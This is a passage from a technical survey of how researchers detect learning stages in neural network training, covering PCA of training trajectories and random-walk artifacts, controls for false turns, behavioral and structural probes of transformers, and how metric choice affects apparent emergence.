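To compare the models, Carroll and colleagues used 512 sequences that all shared one hidden vector, which was in the training set of every model with a finite M. They recorded only the 16 predictions for each sequence and left out the unused outputs that Hoogland and colleagues had included. This gave 8,192 numbers per checkpoint, and they combined the 2,203 checkpoints from each of the 24 runs into a single matrix. Analyzing the runs jointly gives all the models the same axes. With separate analyses, a turn in one plot might not have meant the same thing as a turn in another.

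The first component closely followed each model's loss on the 512 sequences. The second corresponded to the difference between ridge regression and memorization. Together, the two components captured only 27.5 percent of the variance. The researchers added the ideal predictors to the finished plot but did not include them in the matrix, so the predictors did not influence the choice of axes.

The paths depended on M:

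- **Few vectors.** The model went straight toward the memorizing predictor.
- **An intermediate number.** The model first moved toward ridge regression, then turned and ended near the memorizing predictor. The detour grew with M.
- **362 or more.** The model went to ridge regression and stayed there.

The models with 182 and 256 vectors ended somewhere in between.

Carroll and colleagues found separate evidence for the detour by testing the models on new hidden vectors, where ridge regression does well and memorization does badly. For M between 16 and 128, the loss on these vectors first fell and then rose, so the models gained a general ability and later lost it. The loss was lowest at about step 2,600 for M = 16, 3,300 for M = 46 and 14,700 for M = 128, and the second component turned at about the same steps.

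The researchers say they trust the turns only because the loss on new vectors is consistent with them, since PCA can produce similar turns from a random process. In this study, essential dynamics described a change that another measurement had confirmed, but did not date a boundary on its own.

The second component depended most on the third, fourth and fifth predictions in each sequence, which further supports this interpretation. The two strategies differ most on early predictions, because a model with few examples has to rely more on what it expects the hidden vector to be. After many examples, both strategies give almost the same answer, so it is hard to tell from late predictions which one a model is using.

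The choice of checkpoints also affected the curves. The main analysis combined evenly and logarithmically spaced checkpoints. The logarithmic ones alone gave similar curves, but the evenly spaced ones alone gave clearly different ones. PCA treats each checkpoint as one data point, so a period with more checkpoints has more influence on the axes. In the example of groups A and B, if nine-tenths of the checkpoints come from the first half of training, the first component no longer weights both groups equally and lies only 17 degrees from the direction of pure progress on group A. The number of input sequences mattered much less, and the curves were fairly stable with just 16.

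### Loss, complexity and the detour

Carroll and colleagues explain the detour with the trade-off in the free energy formula. They propose that, at intermediate values of M, ridge regression has a higher loss but a lower LLC than memorization and is therefore favored only at first. To test this, they estimated the LLC of the fully trained models. For models that had memorized their vectors, the estimate rose with M and passed the estimate for ridge regression at about the values of M where the detour began to appear, as the explanation requires. Above M = 32 it unexpectedly leveled off, possibly because the models only partly implemented the memorizing predictor.

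The formula also predicts that models should eventually memorize the vectors for every finite M. But the models trained on 362 or more vectors were still using ridge regression after 150,000 steps. They may have been too small to memorize so many vectors, been trained too briefly, or lost the ability to change. The researchers could not decide between these explanations, and they say gradient training may also differ from Bayesian inference here.

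They then estimated the LLC throughout training to compare it directly with the paths in function space. For some of the smaller intermediate values of M, the estimate spiked at about the step where the model turned away from ridge regression. For larger intermediate values, the spike was weaker or missing, even though the models' behavior clearly changed. In these models, the turn came near or during a fall in the LLC that affected all the models and may have hidden the spike. An analyst using only the LLC curve could have missed the change from a general solution to a memorized one.

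## False patterns in principal components of trajectories

PCA can show a smooth turn in a training path even if training did not change direction. Checkpoints saved close together give more similar outputs than checkpoints saved far apart, so the first component tends to order them from early to late. The second component's scores must be uncorrelated with the first's, so they usually separate the middle of training from both ends. Plotting one component against the other then produces an arch.

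*Spaghetti's Shadows are Spirali-Shaped* describes an early example of this problem, in which a 2016 workshop paper applied PCA to a network's saved parameters and found oscillations its author could not explain.

### Random walks in many dimensions

Each step of a random walk is independent of all earlier ones, so the walk has no target and no stages. *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training* (Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein, 2018) derives the result of applying PCA to such a walk. If the space has many more dimensions than the walk has steps, the steps are nearly perpendicular to one another. By Pythagoras' theorem, the squared distance between two positions is then proportional to the number of steps between them. All such walks therefore have nearly the same shape, so PCA gives nearly the same result for each.

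For a walk of n steps, the variance along component k is proportional to

1 / (2[1 − cos(πk/n)]) ≈ n² / (π²k²).

These values add up to n²/6, so component k holds a share 6/(π²k²) of the total variance. Its score at step t is proportional to

(1/k) cos(kπt/n).

The first score falls steadily, the second reverses direction once, and the third reverses twice. Plotting one cosine against another gives a Lissajous curve. In a simulated walk of 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions, the scores differed from these cosines by less than the width of the plotted lines. The result holds for any distribution of steps with zero mean and finite variance, as long as the steps spread over enough directions.

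The plots can make a trajectory look as if it returns to its start when it doesn't. The score on the second principal component ends at the value where it started, although the last position is the farthest from the first.

The blog post *The purposeful drunkard* shows the effect with simulated random walks. A walk in 5 dimensions still looks random when plotted on its first two principal components, but in 100 or 500 dimensions the path looks directed. The author had been misled by the same effect in SGLD, the sampler used to estimate the LLC. The sampler's top two components traced a curved path, and he and a colleague concluded that the sampler was drifting in some hidden direction, although their other measurements showed no bias. He later realized that a random walk gives similar pictures.

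PCA can also produce false patterns without randomness. Shinn (2023), in *Phantom oscillations in principal component analysis*, showed that PCA finds oscillations in data that are merely smooth in time or space, or that consist of shifted copies of one signal. Dyer and Kording (2023), in a commentary on that paper, *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best*, stress that very different datasets can have the same components. Their examples are a single cloud of points, a mixture of several clouds and the outline of a dinosaur.

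### Learning in sequence gives the same arch

Suppose a network learns 100 unrelated skills one after another. Each takes the same time and affects a separate set of outputs, so learning each one moves the network in a direction at right angles to all the earlier ones. The distances between checkpoints are then almost the same as in a random walk, so PCA gives almost the same cosines and variance shares.

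This training run has 99 real boundaries, but the plot of the first two components turns at only one of them, between skills 50 and 51. The turn marks the middle of the sequence, and the boundary there is no more important than the others.

The example also shows that a path can resemble a random walk while the network is learning. *The purposeful drunkard* claims that a random walk in a learning process means nothing is being learned, which is too strong if the only evidence is a PCA plot.

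### Variance shares of the two transformers

A random walk in very many dimensions has an even larger share of its variance in the top three components than either transformer does, so the transformers' large shares don't show that a few directions dominate training. The comparison below sets the shares that Hoogland and colleagues published beside the formula 6/(π²k²). This comparison appears in neither their preprint nor Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein's paper.

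| | Component 1 | Component 2 | Component 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random walk | 0.61 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.83 |
| Language model | 0.56 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.78 |
| Regression transformer | 0.65 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.78 |

The language model's shares are close to the random walk's, so they are not evidence of stages. They also don't show that training was random, because the 100-skill example would give nearly the same shares.

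The regression transformer fits the random walk less well, because its second share is only about half the random walk's. A steady drift in one direction would not explain the difference, since enough drift to raise the first share to 0.65 would leave about 0.14 for the second and 0.06 for the third. The transformer's path must have some other structure, but the shares do not show whether that structure consists of stages.

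### The midpoint of a random walk

A form must have a vertex or cusp at the same step in all three plots. The cosine formula shows how close a random walk comes to meeting this requirement.

Let u = π(t/n − 1/2), so that u = 0 at the midpoint, and scale the scores so that the first runs from 1 to −1. Then

y₁ = −sin u, y₂ = −½ cos 2u, y₃ = ⅓ sin 3u.

At the midpoint, the three plots look like this:

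- **Components 1 and 2.** The curve is the parabola y₂ = y₁² − ½, which has a vertex here. Its osculating circle has radius ½ and is centered on the origin.
- **Components 2 and 3.** The curve is symmetric about the second axis and also has a vertex. The circle again has radius ½ and is centered on the origin.
- **Components 1 and 3.** The curve is y₃ = (4/3)y₁³ − y₁, which has an inflection here. Its curvature passes through zero as it starts to bend the other way, so it has no osculating circle.

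A walk without stages therefore has vertices at its midpoint in two of the three plots, and the two circles have matching centers. A vertex in one or even two plots is thus weak evidence of a stage. The midpoint is not a form, because the third plot has no vertex there. No other step inside the walk can be a form, because the parabola has no other vertex. Away from the midpoint, the closest that vertices come to coinciding is at 32 percent of the walk in the plot of components 1 and 3 and 37 percent in the plot of components 2 and 3.

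This supports Hoogland and colleagues' decision to interpret only features that appear in all three plots. However, the forms they identify meet the definition only approximately, and the calculation covers only walks with equal steps. Simulations could show how often a more realistic random walk produces an approximate form, but the preprint does not report this.

A random walk can also reproduce the flat bottom in the squared distance to f*. Over the middle fifth of the walk, the squared distance to the point (0, ¼, 0), in the units above and measured across all components, changes by only 0.2 percent. By comparison, the longest range of influence that Hoogland and colleagues report for a form covers 15 percent of the run.

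The comparison is somewhat unfair to the researchers, who read f* off the plots, whereas the only reason to pick (0, ¼, 0) is that it makes the distance flat. Reading f* off the plots of a random walk would give the origin instead, and the squared distance to the origin changes by 12 percent over the same stretch. A flat bottom is therefore better evidence if researchers fix f* before they look at the distance.

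### Walks with shrinking steps

The language model's first form is at step 7,000 of 50,000, far from the midpoint. That would be evidence against a random walk only if the model changed by about the same amount at each step, but networks often change faster early in training.

In a random walk that runs from step 1,000 to step 50,000, with a step size proportional to 1/t, the second component turns at √(1,000 × 50,000), or about step 7,100. The first three components explain 0.54, 0.17 and 0.08 of the variance. Both results are close to those of the language model, but the agreement depends on where the walk starts. If it starts at step 100, the turn moves to about step 2,200 and the shares become 0.47, 0.19 and 0.09. So the example does not explain the language model's path, though it does show that a random walk can turn early.

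More generally, when the step size changes slowly, the second component turns roughly where the walk has covered half of its total path length. This is relevant to a conjecture by a commenter on *The purposeful drunkard* who had used the method in his own research. He suggested that, in a process with stages, the first component acts as a "developmental clock". The second component would then turn at the midpoint of development, even if that is far from halfway through the training steps, and later components would divide the halves again. He had only a partial proof and advised readers to treat the idea with caution.

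Under the conjecture, the turn may mark the step by which half of the total change has happened. A random walk with shrinking steps also has such a midpoint, so the turn does not show that one kind of learning ended there and another began.

### Networks compared with random walks

Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein also applied PCA to real training runs. They trained a linear model on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, and they trained ResNet-50-v2, an image network with about 25 million parameters, on the much larger ImageNet collection. They recorded the parameters at every step in three 1,500-step windows at the beginning, middle and end of training, and at wider intervals over the whole run. ResNet has too many parameters for PCA, so they first projected these randomly into 30,000 dimensions.

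In the middle of training, ResNet's plots looked almost identical to those of a random walk, except that the first component held more variance. The network was learning, since it reached 71 percent accuracy on held-out images. The resemblance weakened toward the end of training.

The linear model behaved more like a random walk with a pull toward a central point. Such a walk spreads out at first and gives the usual cosines. Once the pull balances the random steps, the walk wanders at a nearly constant distance from the center, and after long enough the Lissajous curves disappear. So a path that only jitters around a solution for a long time may not produce a clean arch.

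Over the full course of training, the plots for both models resembled those of a random walk with steadily shrinking steps. The researchers tested this with a linear regression model with 10,000 random inputs of equal variance. They measured how fast its training steps shrank, then simulated a random walk whose steps shrank at the same rate. The two sets of plots looked very similar, although a model this simple has no obvious reason to learn in stages.

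This is good evidence that curved paths can appear without stages. It applies only indirectly to essential dynamics, because the experiments used parameters rather than outputs.

### The preprint's own warning

At the end of the preprint's Appendix B, Hoogland and colleagues recommend treating Lissajous curves as the null hypothesis, the result to expect if nothing special happened. They accept that a turn alone does not establish a developmental event. They also warn against dismissing every plot that contains such a curve. The trajectory may follow the cosines for only part of training.

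As a check, they plotted the transformers' first four scores over time beside those of a simulated Brownian motion (the continuous version of a random walk) with 5,000 time steps in 10,000 dimensions. Many of the transformers' scores resembled the simulation's cosine curves only during certain stages.

This check is weaker than it seems because the simulated steps did not shrink over time, and a random walk with shrinking steps also departs from regular cosines when plotted against training steps. The comparison suggests that the transformers did not follow a random walk with equal steps, but it does not rule out a walk whose step size changes as the network's does.

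### Controls for false turns

A fairer comparison would give the random walk the network's own step sizes:

1. Measure how far the outputs move between each pair of neighboring checkpoints.
2. Build a random path with the same distances in the same order, but with random directions.
3. Apply the same PCA, smoothing and search for forms.
4. Repeat this many times, and count how often a form as good as the published one appears.

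The distances must keep their original order so that the random path slows down when the network does. The random directions should also be weighted toward the outputs that vary most in the real run, since a path confined to fewer directions can have different principal components.

*Progressive Cramming* (2026) applies a similar control to a different kind of path, the one an embedding (a list of numbers that stands for text) takes during compression. The control keeps the sizes of the real steps but shuffles their order and randomizes their directions. For some of the smaller models, the real paths needed 82 to 89 percent as many components as the random ones to capture 99 percent of the variance, so much of their apparent simplicity could come from random-walk geometry. The paper also compared the paths with a smooth curve, but every run passed, so the test could not separate real clusters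 from wandering.

Artificial paths, often called surrogates, can also be made by shuffling. One commenter on *The purposeful drunkard* proposed a permutation test, which compares the real components with those from shuffled data. Reordering whole checkpoints doesn't change the components, because PCA ignores order. Shuffling each output separately destroys the smoothness, so almost any slowly changing network would pass the test. A more useful surrogate shuffles the changes between checkpoints and adds them up again. This keeps the start and end of the real path but removes any sequence in the learning.

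Carroll and colleagues' curves are stable when fewer input sequences are used, but this does not rule out a false turn, because other inputs of the same kind leave the relative distances between checkpoints almost unchanged. A more informative test would use inputs that do not involve the supposed change. For example, if the language model's turn at step 17,700 reflects induction, it should weaken on text without repeated patterns.

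Repeating the run with another random seed has the same limitation. If step sizes follow a similar schedule in each run, a false turn should appear at about the same step every time.

Changing the time window may be the easiest useful control because it needs no new training or simulation. A random walk with equal steps turns at step 25,000 when the analysis covers steps 0 to 50,000, but at step 10,000 when it covers only the first 20,000. A turn caused by a real event should stay close to the same step. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein came close to this test by analyzing three windows, and they found an arch in ResNet's trajectory even in a 1,500-step window from the middle of training. But they were not trying to date a change and did not check whether a particular turn stayed at the same step.

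Analyzing several runs together also helps. The first two components of Carroll and colleagues' joint analysis explained 27.5 percent of the variance, compared with about 7 percent for 24 independent random walks with equal steps and a common starting point. The runs clearly shared some directions of change, though this is not surprising because the models had the same initial parameters and closely related tasks.

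| Control | Expected result if the turn is false | Use on training trajectories |
|---|---|---|
| Random walk with matched step sizes | Similar turns appear | Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein matched the overall rate of shrinking for a linear model's parameters |
| Shuffled changes between checkpoints | Similar turns appear if the steps are equal | Proposed in general terms, but not run on the two transformers |
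| More or fewer inputs of the same kind | The turn stays | Carroll and colleagues varied the number of sequences |
| Inputs that do not involve the change | The turn usually stays | Not reported for the published forms |
| Different time window | The turn moves | Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein used three windows, on parameters only |

Hoogland and colleagues report only the visual comparison with Brownian motion for the six published forms. They do not report results for a random walk with matched step sizes, for shuffled changes or for a different time window.

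Methods other than PCA can also produce false patterns. *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* (2025) plots the training of the Pythia language models with t-SNE, a nonlinear method designed to keep similar checkpoints close together. Its appendix discusses oscillations that may be artifacts, and compares the oscillations late in the training of a 2.8-billion-parameter model under several t-SNE settings.

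## Behavioral and structural probes

A plot of principal components can show that a network's outputs changed direction, but not what the network learned. To find that out, researchers use probes. Each probe measures one chosen behavior or internal structure, so researchers have to know what to look for. Hoogland and colleagues describe their own probes as post hoc because they chose them to interpret stages they had already found with the LLC. This limits how far the probes can confirm the stage boundaries.

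### Behavioral probes

The bigram score measures how closely a language model's predictions match simple statistics about pairs of tokens. Hoogland and colleagues counted how often each token t′ follows each token t in the training data, which gives a probability q(t′|t). The score at one position is the cross-entropy

−Σ q(t′|t) log p(t′),

where p is the model's prediction and the sum covers the 5,000 tokens in the vocabulary. They averaged it over 5,000 fixed positions. The score cannot fall below the entropy of q, and its distance from this floor is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between q and the model's prediction. A score near the floor shows that the model predicts much as if it could see only the current token.

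The n-gram score tests whether the model has learned common longer sequences. To find such sequences, the researchers used the full vocabulary of GPT-2, an older language model, whose 50,257 tokens include many frequent words and word parts. They split each of these tokens into pieces from their own smaller vocabulary. "Linux", for example, becomes "L", "in" and "ux", a sequence of three tokens. For each length n they kept the first 1,000 sequences and calculated

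(average loss at position n of ordinary text) / (average loss on the last token of the common sequences).

The numerator corrects for general progress in using context. A rising score means the model is improving faster on the common sequences than on ordinary text of the same length.

The in-context learning score is the loss at the 500th token minus the loss at the 50th. Olsson and colleagues chose these positions "somewhat arbitrarily" but report that other choices lead to the same conclusions. Because the score is a difference, it would also become more negative if the model got worse at the 50th token and stayed the same at the 500th. The score also does not identify the mechanism behind an improvement in in-context learning.

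Hoogland and colleagues calculated two such scores for the regression transformer. The error on the fourth problem minus the error on the first shows how well the model locates the hidden vector. The error on the eighth minus the error on the fourth shows how well it refines its estimate with more examples. They also tracked the average squared prediction, which is zero for a model that makes the best possible guess without using the examples.

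Another probe tests the regression transformer on unusually large inputs, drawn from N(0, gI) instead of N(0, I). The researchers divided the loss by g² to make different values of g comparable, which suggests that g multiplies the inputs themselves. Multiplying their variance by g would increase the squared answers only by a factor of g. Because the notation is ambiguous, g = 3 could mean inputs 3 times or about 1.7 times their normal size.

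### Structural probes

The simplest structural probe removes a component and measures how much worse the model performs. The language model has a positional embedding, a set of learned numbers that lets the attention heads take a token's position into account. Hoogland and colleagues set these numbers to zero at each checkpoint and compared the model's loss with and without the change at 13 positions between 1 and 1,000. An increase in loss shows that the model depends on position, but not what it uses position for.

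Two other probes measure where an attention head attends. A head divides its attention among the current and earlier tokens in shares that add up to 1. The previous-token score is the share that goes from the last token of a sequence to the one just before it. The researchers averaged this score over 10,000 sequences of 16 to 64 random tokens, so that real phrases could not affect where the head attended.

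The prefix-matching score detects induction heads. Each of its 10,000 test sequences has 128 tokens and contains a random token A twice, with token B directly after the first A. All other tokens are random. At the second A, an induction head should attend to B, and Olsson and colleagues define the score as attention to that token. The main text of the 2024 preprint uses the same definition, but its appendix and the appendix of the final version describe attention to the first A. This is probably an error in the text, because a working induction head would get a low score under that definition, while the published scores rise for the heads that complete the circuit.

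Neither score shows whether a head affects the output. An induction head must also make the attended token more likely, which prefix matching does not test.

Composition scores need no input text because they come from the weights alone. One matrix, W_OV, determines what a first-layer head writes into the model's internal record for each token. Another, W_QK, determines what a second-layer head looks for there. The score for K-composition, the kind that the induction circuit needs, is

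‖W_QK W_OV‖ / (‖W_QK‖ ‖W_OV‖),

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. A high score means that the second head searches the same directions that the first head writes to. For two matrices with unrelated random orientations in the model's 256 dimensions, the score would typically be about 1/√256, or 0.06, so a small positive value is no sign of a circuit. Even a high score shows only that the heads can communicate.

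The last structural probe follows the weights of the regression transformer's final normalization layer. This layer standardizes each of the model's 64 internal dimensions to a value zᵢ, multiplies it by a weight aᵢ and adds a bias cᵢ. The prediction is then

ŷ = b + Σ uᵢ(aᵢzᵢ + cᵢ),

with learned numbers uᵢ and b. If aᵢ is zero, whatever the network computes in dimension i no longer affects the prediction. The researchers plotted the weights over training, along with the fraction whose size was below 0.1. This is stronger evidence than an attention score because the formula shows exactly what a zero weight does. In practice, though, the weights become very small rather than exactly zero.

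### What changes in the language model

During stage LM1, which ends at step 900, the bigram score falls to its minimum, about 0.3 nats above the floor. The model therefore gives the next token, on (geometric) average, about 74 percent of the probability that the bigram table gives it. The clearest improvements are in pairs that form common words, such as "te" followed by "ll". Hoogland and colleagues suspect that the small vocabulary makes the plateau at the end of this stage more prominent, because each pair would be rarer in a larger vocabulary.

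Bigram learning may continue after the minimum. The model moves away from bigram predictions after that point because it uses more context. If it began using more context before it had fully learned the bigrams, the minimum is only the step at which the two trends balanced. That would also explain why the score never reaches the floor.

Before stage LM2, which ends at step 6,500, removing the positional embedding barely changes the loss at any tested position. Once the stage begins, the loss without the embedding diverges from the loss with it. The n-gram scores for sequences of three and four tokens also rise to several times their baseline of 1. The two changes are related, since a model must use token order to predict "ux" after "L" and "in".

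The positional embedding becomes more orderly. PCA of its vectors at a single checkpoint produced the curves typical of a random walk, but by step 6,400 the first component held 94.2 percent of the variance, compared with about 61 percent for a random walk. The positions therefore lie almost along a line, which would make it easier for a head to attend to several recent tokens.

The second-layer heads 1:6 and 1:7, which later become induction heads, start to compose with several first-layer heads near the beginning of LM2. Their attention patterns do not yet show induction, so the circuit seems to start forming thousands of steps before the attention probes detect induction. During LM3 and LM4, the two heads keep composing with the previous-token heads 0:1 and 0:4, while their composition scores with other heads fall.

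Stage LM3 ends at step 8,500 and LM4 at step 17,000. The previous-token scores of heads 0:1 and 0:4 begin to rise in LM3 and continue to rise in LM4. In LM4, the prefix-matching scores of heads 1:6 and 1:7 also rise, and the in-context learning score drops. This order fits the way the induction circuit works, but the stages do not separate its two halves cleanly, since the previous-token heads are still developing while the induction heads form.

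Hoogland and colleagues found no significant changes in stage LM5, which ends at step 50,000. This result covers only the probes they used, and the refined LLCs of the multigram heads were still changing during the stage.

The one-layer comparison model shows the same changes at step 900, including a sudden improvement in its n-gram scores. It cannot form the induction circuit, so these early changes do not depend on the circuit developing later.

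### What changes in the regression transformer

Slightly after stage LR1 ends at step 1,000, the model's average squared prediction falls to about 0.1, compared with 4.125 for the answers, so the model is close to always predicting zero. Hoogland and colleagues also trained models on a finite set of hidden vectors whose average was not exactly zero. At their closest, these models' predictions were nearer to predictions based on that average than to zero. The early solution is therefore better described as learning the average task than as learning to output zero. This evidence is flawed because the additional models had a higher learning rate and accidentally lacked one of the usual attention matrices.

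In-context learning appears in the first half of stage LR2, which ends at step 40,000. The model first improves on early problems and temporarily gets worse on later ones. From about step 23,000, the score for problems four to eight is stable, while the score for problems one to four keeps improving until the end of training.

Toward the end of LR2, the embedding, which converts the inputs into internal signals, partly collapses. One of its five components then accounts for only 2.9 percent of the variance in these signals, compared with roughly 24 percent for each of the others. Several attention heads also settle into fixed patterns, with some always attending to the previous token, whatever the input numbers are. Hoogland and colleagues measured how fixed the patterns were with the entropy of each head's attention, which is zero when a head attends to a single token, and with a variability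 score, which is zero when the pattern is the same for every input.

During LR3 and LR4, which end at steps 126,000 and 320,000, the weights of the final normalization layer collapse. Meanwhile, the model keeps improving on ordinary sequences but gets worse on large inputs. In LR4 the collapse spreads to earlier layers, especially the normalization before the first attention block. Training used neither weight decay nor dropout, two standard methods that discourage complicated solutions, so the collapse must come from the training process itself.

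In **LR5**, which runs to step 500,000, they again found no significant changes. Performance stays roughly constant on large inputs and continues to improve slowly on early problems.

The large-input probe gives a more detailed timeline than the stages:

- **Steps 1,000 to 4,000.** Predictions for unusual inputs shrink toward zero, even as the model starts to use the examples in ordinary sequences.
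- **Steps 4,000 to 23,000.** Performance recovers for moderately large inputs, with g up to about 32.
- **Steps 23,000 to 80,000.** Predictions for the most extreme inputs move even closer to zero.
- **Steps 75,000 to 130,000.** Predictions for extreme inputs move away from zero again, and performance worsens for g above about 3.

The changes at steps 1,000 and 130,000 are close to LLC boundaries. The others are not, and Hoogland and colleagues suggest that they may indicate substages. The best candidate is the change around step 23,000, when the score for later problems also levels off. The curvature of the loss had started to fall at about step 20,000. Several measurements therefore suggest a change in the middle of LR2, where the LLC method placed no boundary.

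### From a probe curve to a date

A probe gives a curve, and the analyst needs a rule for choosing which training step marks the boundary. Common choices are the step where the change begins, where the curve or its slope reaches a maximum or minimum, where the curve has covered half of its total change (the half-rise), or where it first crosses a fixed threshold.

Suppose an attention score follows the S-shaped curve

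s(t) = 0.8 · exp(−exp(−(t − 10,000)/2,000)).

It starts near 0, rises quickly around step 10,000 and then approaches 0.8 more slowly. The same curve gives five different dates:

| Rule | Step | Stage of the language model |
|---|---|---|
| Onset, at 5 percent of the final height | 7,800 | LM3 |
| Extremum of the slope | 10,000 | LM4 |
| Half-rise, at a score of 0.4 | 10,700 | LM4 |
| Fixed threshold, at a score of 0.5 | 11,500 | LM4 |
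| Completion, at 95 percent of the final height | 15,900 | LM4 |

The dates span more than 8,000 steps, longer than LM1 and LM2 together. The steepest point also moves from step 10,000 to about 10,400 if the analyst measures the slope against log t, as the LLC method does.

The onset is the natural choice for asking whether one structure could have caused another, but it is sensitive to noise because the curve is still nearly flat there. The half-rise is less sensitive to noise, but finding it requires the curve's final height, which is uncertain if the score is still rising when training ends. A fixed threshold can be applied during training, but the step at which the curve crosses it depends on the curve's height. If the same curve leveled off at 0.6 instead of 0.8, it would cross 0.5 at step 13,400, although its half-rise would not move. If it leveled off at 0.45, it would never cross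 0.5.

Hoogland and colleagues date changes using a different feature for each probe: the minimum of the bigram score, the point where the two loss curves separate for the positional embedding, and the stages in which the scores rise for the attention heads. Each choice is reasonable for its curve, but the resulting dates are not directly comparable. A minimum at step 900 and a separation at step 900 may come from the same event or from two overlapping ones.

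### The order in which skills emerge

The order in which a model learns several skills may be a more robust result than the date of any one skill, because the date depends heavily on the rule used to set it. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested this in *What Do Language Models Learn and When?* on public language models from four families, with 410 million to 13 billion parameters. They used 53 simple tasks, such as copying a string or turning a verb into its "-ing" form, and 38 composite tasks that chain simple ones together, such as turning "run" into "RUNNING". A model gets credit only if its answer exactly matches the correct one.

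For each model, they examined about 20 checkpoints from at most the first trillion training tokens. They dated each skill in two ways. An absolute threshold marks the first checkpoint where accuracy exceeds a fixed level, such as 80 percent. A relative threshold marks the first checkpoint where accuracy reaches a given fraction of that model's best result on the task.

With an absolute threshold of 80 percent, the order was similar across models. The rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones, averaged 0.81 over 45 pairs of models and ranged from 0.64 to 0.93. Copying came early in all of them, followed by simple string operations, word forms, translation and a long tail of harder tasks. The number of training tokens needed for each skill varied much more. A comparison of 36 pairs shows how much the consistency depends on the rule:

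| Rule | Mean correlation | Lowest correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 50 percent accuracy | 0.86 | 0.60 |
| 80 percent accuracy at three checkpoints in a row | 0.79 | 0.60 |
| 50 percent of the model's best accuracy | 0.53 | 0.09 |
| 80 percent of the model's best accuracy | 0.50 | 0.08 |

Liu and colleagues suggest that a relative threshold can give an acquisition date for a skill that a weak model never really acquires. If a model's best accuracy on a task is 10 percent, it passes the 50 percent relative threshold at 5 percent accuracy. Some of the tasks have just 20 questions, so one lucky answer would be enough to pass. The researchers believe their absolute thresholds capture the point at which the model can actually perform the computation.

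This explanation is plausible, but part of the agreement under absolute thresholds may reflect which tasks the models learn rather than when they learn them. Liu and colleagues put all tasks that a model never learns into one group at the end of the order. If two models failed the same half of the tasks and learned the other half in unrelated orders, their rank correlation would still be about 0.86, because the same tasks would be tied at the end of both orders. If they failed the same quarter, it would be about 0.57. Restricting the calculation to tasks that both models learn would separate agreement in timing from agreement in difficulty.

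Composite tasks usually emerged at the same time as their components or later (54 of 76 cases). In 19 cases the composite came before one component, and in 3 it came before both. The three clearest exceptions all involved finding a first letter. The simple version of this task can use a whole sentence, whereas the composites use single words, so the supposed component may have been harder than the composite.

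### Sudden change and the choice of metric

A sharp rise in a probe curve may not mean that the network changed suddenly. This argument comes from a debate about model size. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. Many of the reported abilities seemed to appear abruptly at a certain size. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argued that the jumps could come from metrics that make gradual improvement look sudden. The same reasoning applies when the horizontal axis is training time instead of size.

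Exact-match scoring can make a gradual improvement look late and sudden. Suppose a model has to produce a ten-token answer and gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others, so the chance of an exact match is p¹⁰. If p rises linearly from 0 to 1 over 10,000 steps, per-token accuracy passes one half at step 5,000, but exact-match accuracy does so only at about step 9,330. Exact-match accuracy also climbs from 5 to 95 percent in about 2,500 steps, compared with 9,000 steps for per-token accuracy.

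A threshold can have a similar effect. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes a test that reports success whenever a hidden score Z exceeds a level τ. The success rate can jump as Z passes τ, even if Z changes smoothly.

Later researchers replaced such metrics with continuous ones to see whether the jumps would disappear. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) did this with intermediate checkpoints on two collections of multiple-choice exam questions. Its continuous metrics were the probability of the correct answer and the Brier score, which measures the squared error of the predicted probabilities. Like accuracy, both improved markedly once the training loss fell below a certain level. The Brier score had already been improving before that point, although it was no better than guessing. Performance therefore bends when plotted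 against loss, but the bend could be much more gradual when plotted against training steps, because loss often falls slowly late in training.

*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compares models trained with different random seeds. On an addition task, the runs formed two clusters, those that succeeded and those that failed. The clusters remained when the loss on the worst-predicted token of each answer replaced exact-match accuracy. This is good evidence that the split was not created by a threshold in the accuracy metric, but because the comparison is between runs, it cannot show when a transition happens within a single run.

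Continuous metrics can also hide a real change. *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2024) criticizes token edit distance, which counts the changes needed to turn a model's answer into the correct one. On a word-unscrambling task, this metric barely distinguished easy questions from hard ones and was only weakly related to exact-match accuracy. A smooth curve is poor evidence of gradual learning if the metric measures the skill poorly.

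Another approach looks for several continuous measures that change together. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports simultaneous jumps during training in measures that include word length and vocabulary use. Jumps in several measures at once are less likely to be an artifact of one metric. But the measures all describe the model's language, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between unrelated measurements. The November 2026 survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported jumps but not all of them. According to the survey, it is still an open question which behavioral changes reflect changes in a model's internal mechanisms.

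Most of Hoogland and colleagues' probes are continuous, but they can still distort the pace of learning. The n-gram score, for example, is the loss on ordinary text divided by the loss on common sequences. If the loss on common sequences falls steadily from 4 to 3, 2 and 1 while the loss on ordinary text stays at 4, the score rises from 1 to 1.33, 2 and 4, so steady learning appears to accelerate.

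Attention scores have a similar problem. A head first gives every token a raw score and then converts these scores into shares with an exponential formula. Suppose the correct token competes with 99 others that all have a raw score of 0. If its own raw score is a, it receives a share of

eᵃ / (eᵃ + 99).

If a rises by 1 every 1,000 steps, the share passes 5 percent at step 1,650, 50 percent at step 4,600 and 95 percent at step 7,540. The curve is S-shaped and appears to have a beginning and an end, although the raw score rises at a constant rate.

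This may help explain why the future induction heads compose before their attention patterns change. Small gains in the raw scores hardly affect the attention shares at first, but the new connection can already show up in a composition score, which is computed directly from the weights. Tracking the raw scores over LM2 would show whether the heads were already getting better at finding the right token before their attention patterns visibly changed.

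## Other automatic detectors of training transitions

Several other methods use an algorithm to search for changes in general measurements of a network's weights, outputs, internal representations or losses on single examples. Unlike probes, they don't require the analyst to decide in advance what to measure, and unlike LLC curves, they don't require compute-intensive sampling at every checkpoint. The definition of a transition varies between methods.

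### Hidden Markov models of training runs

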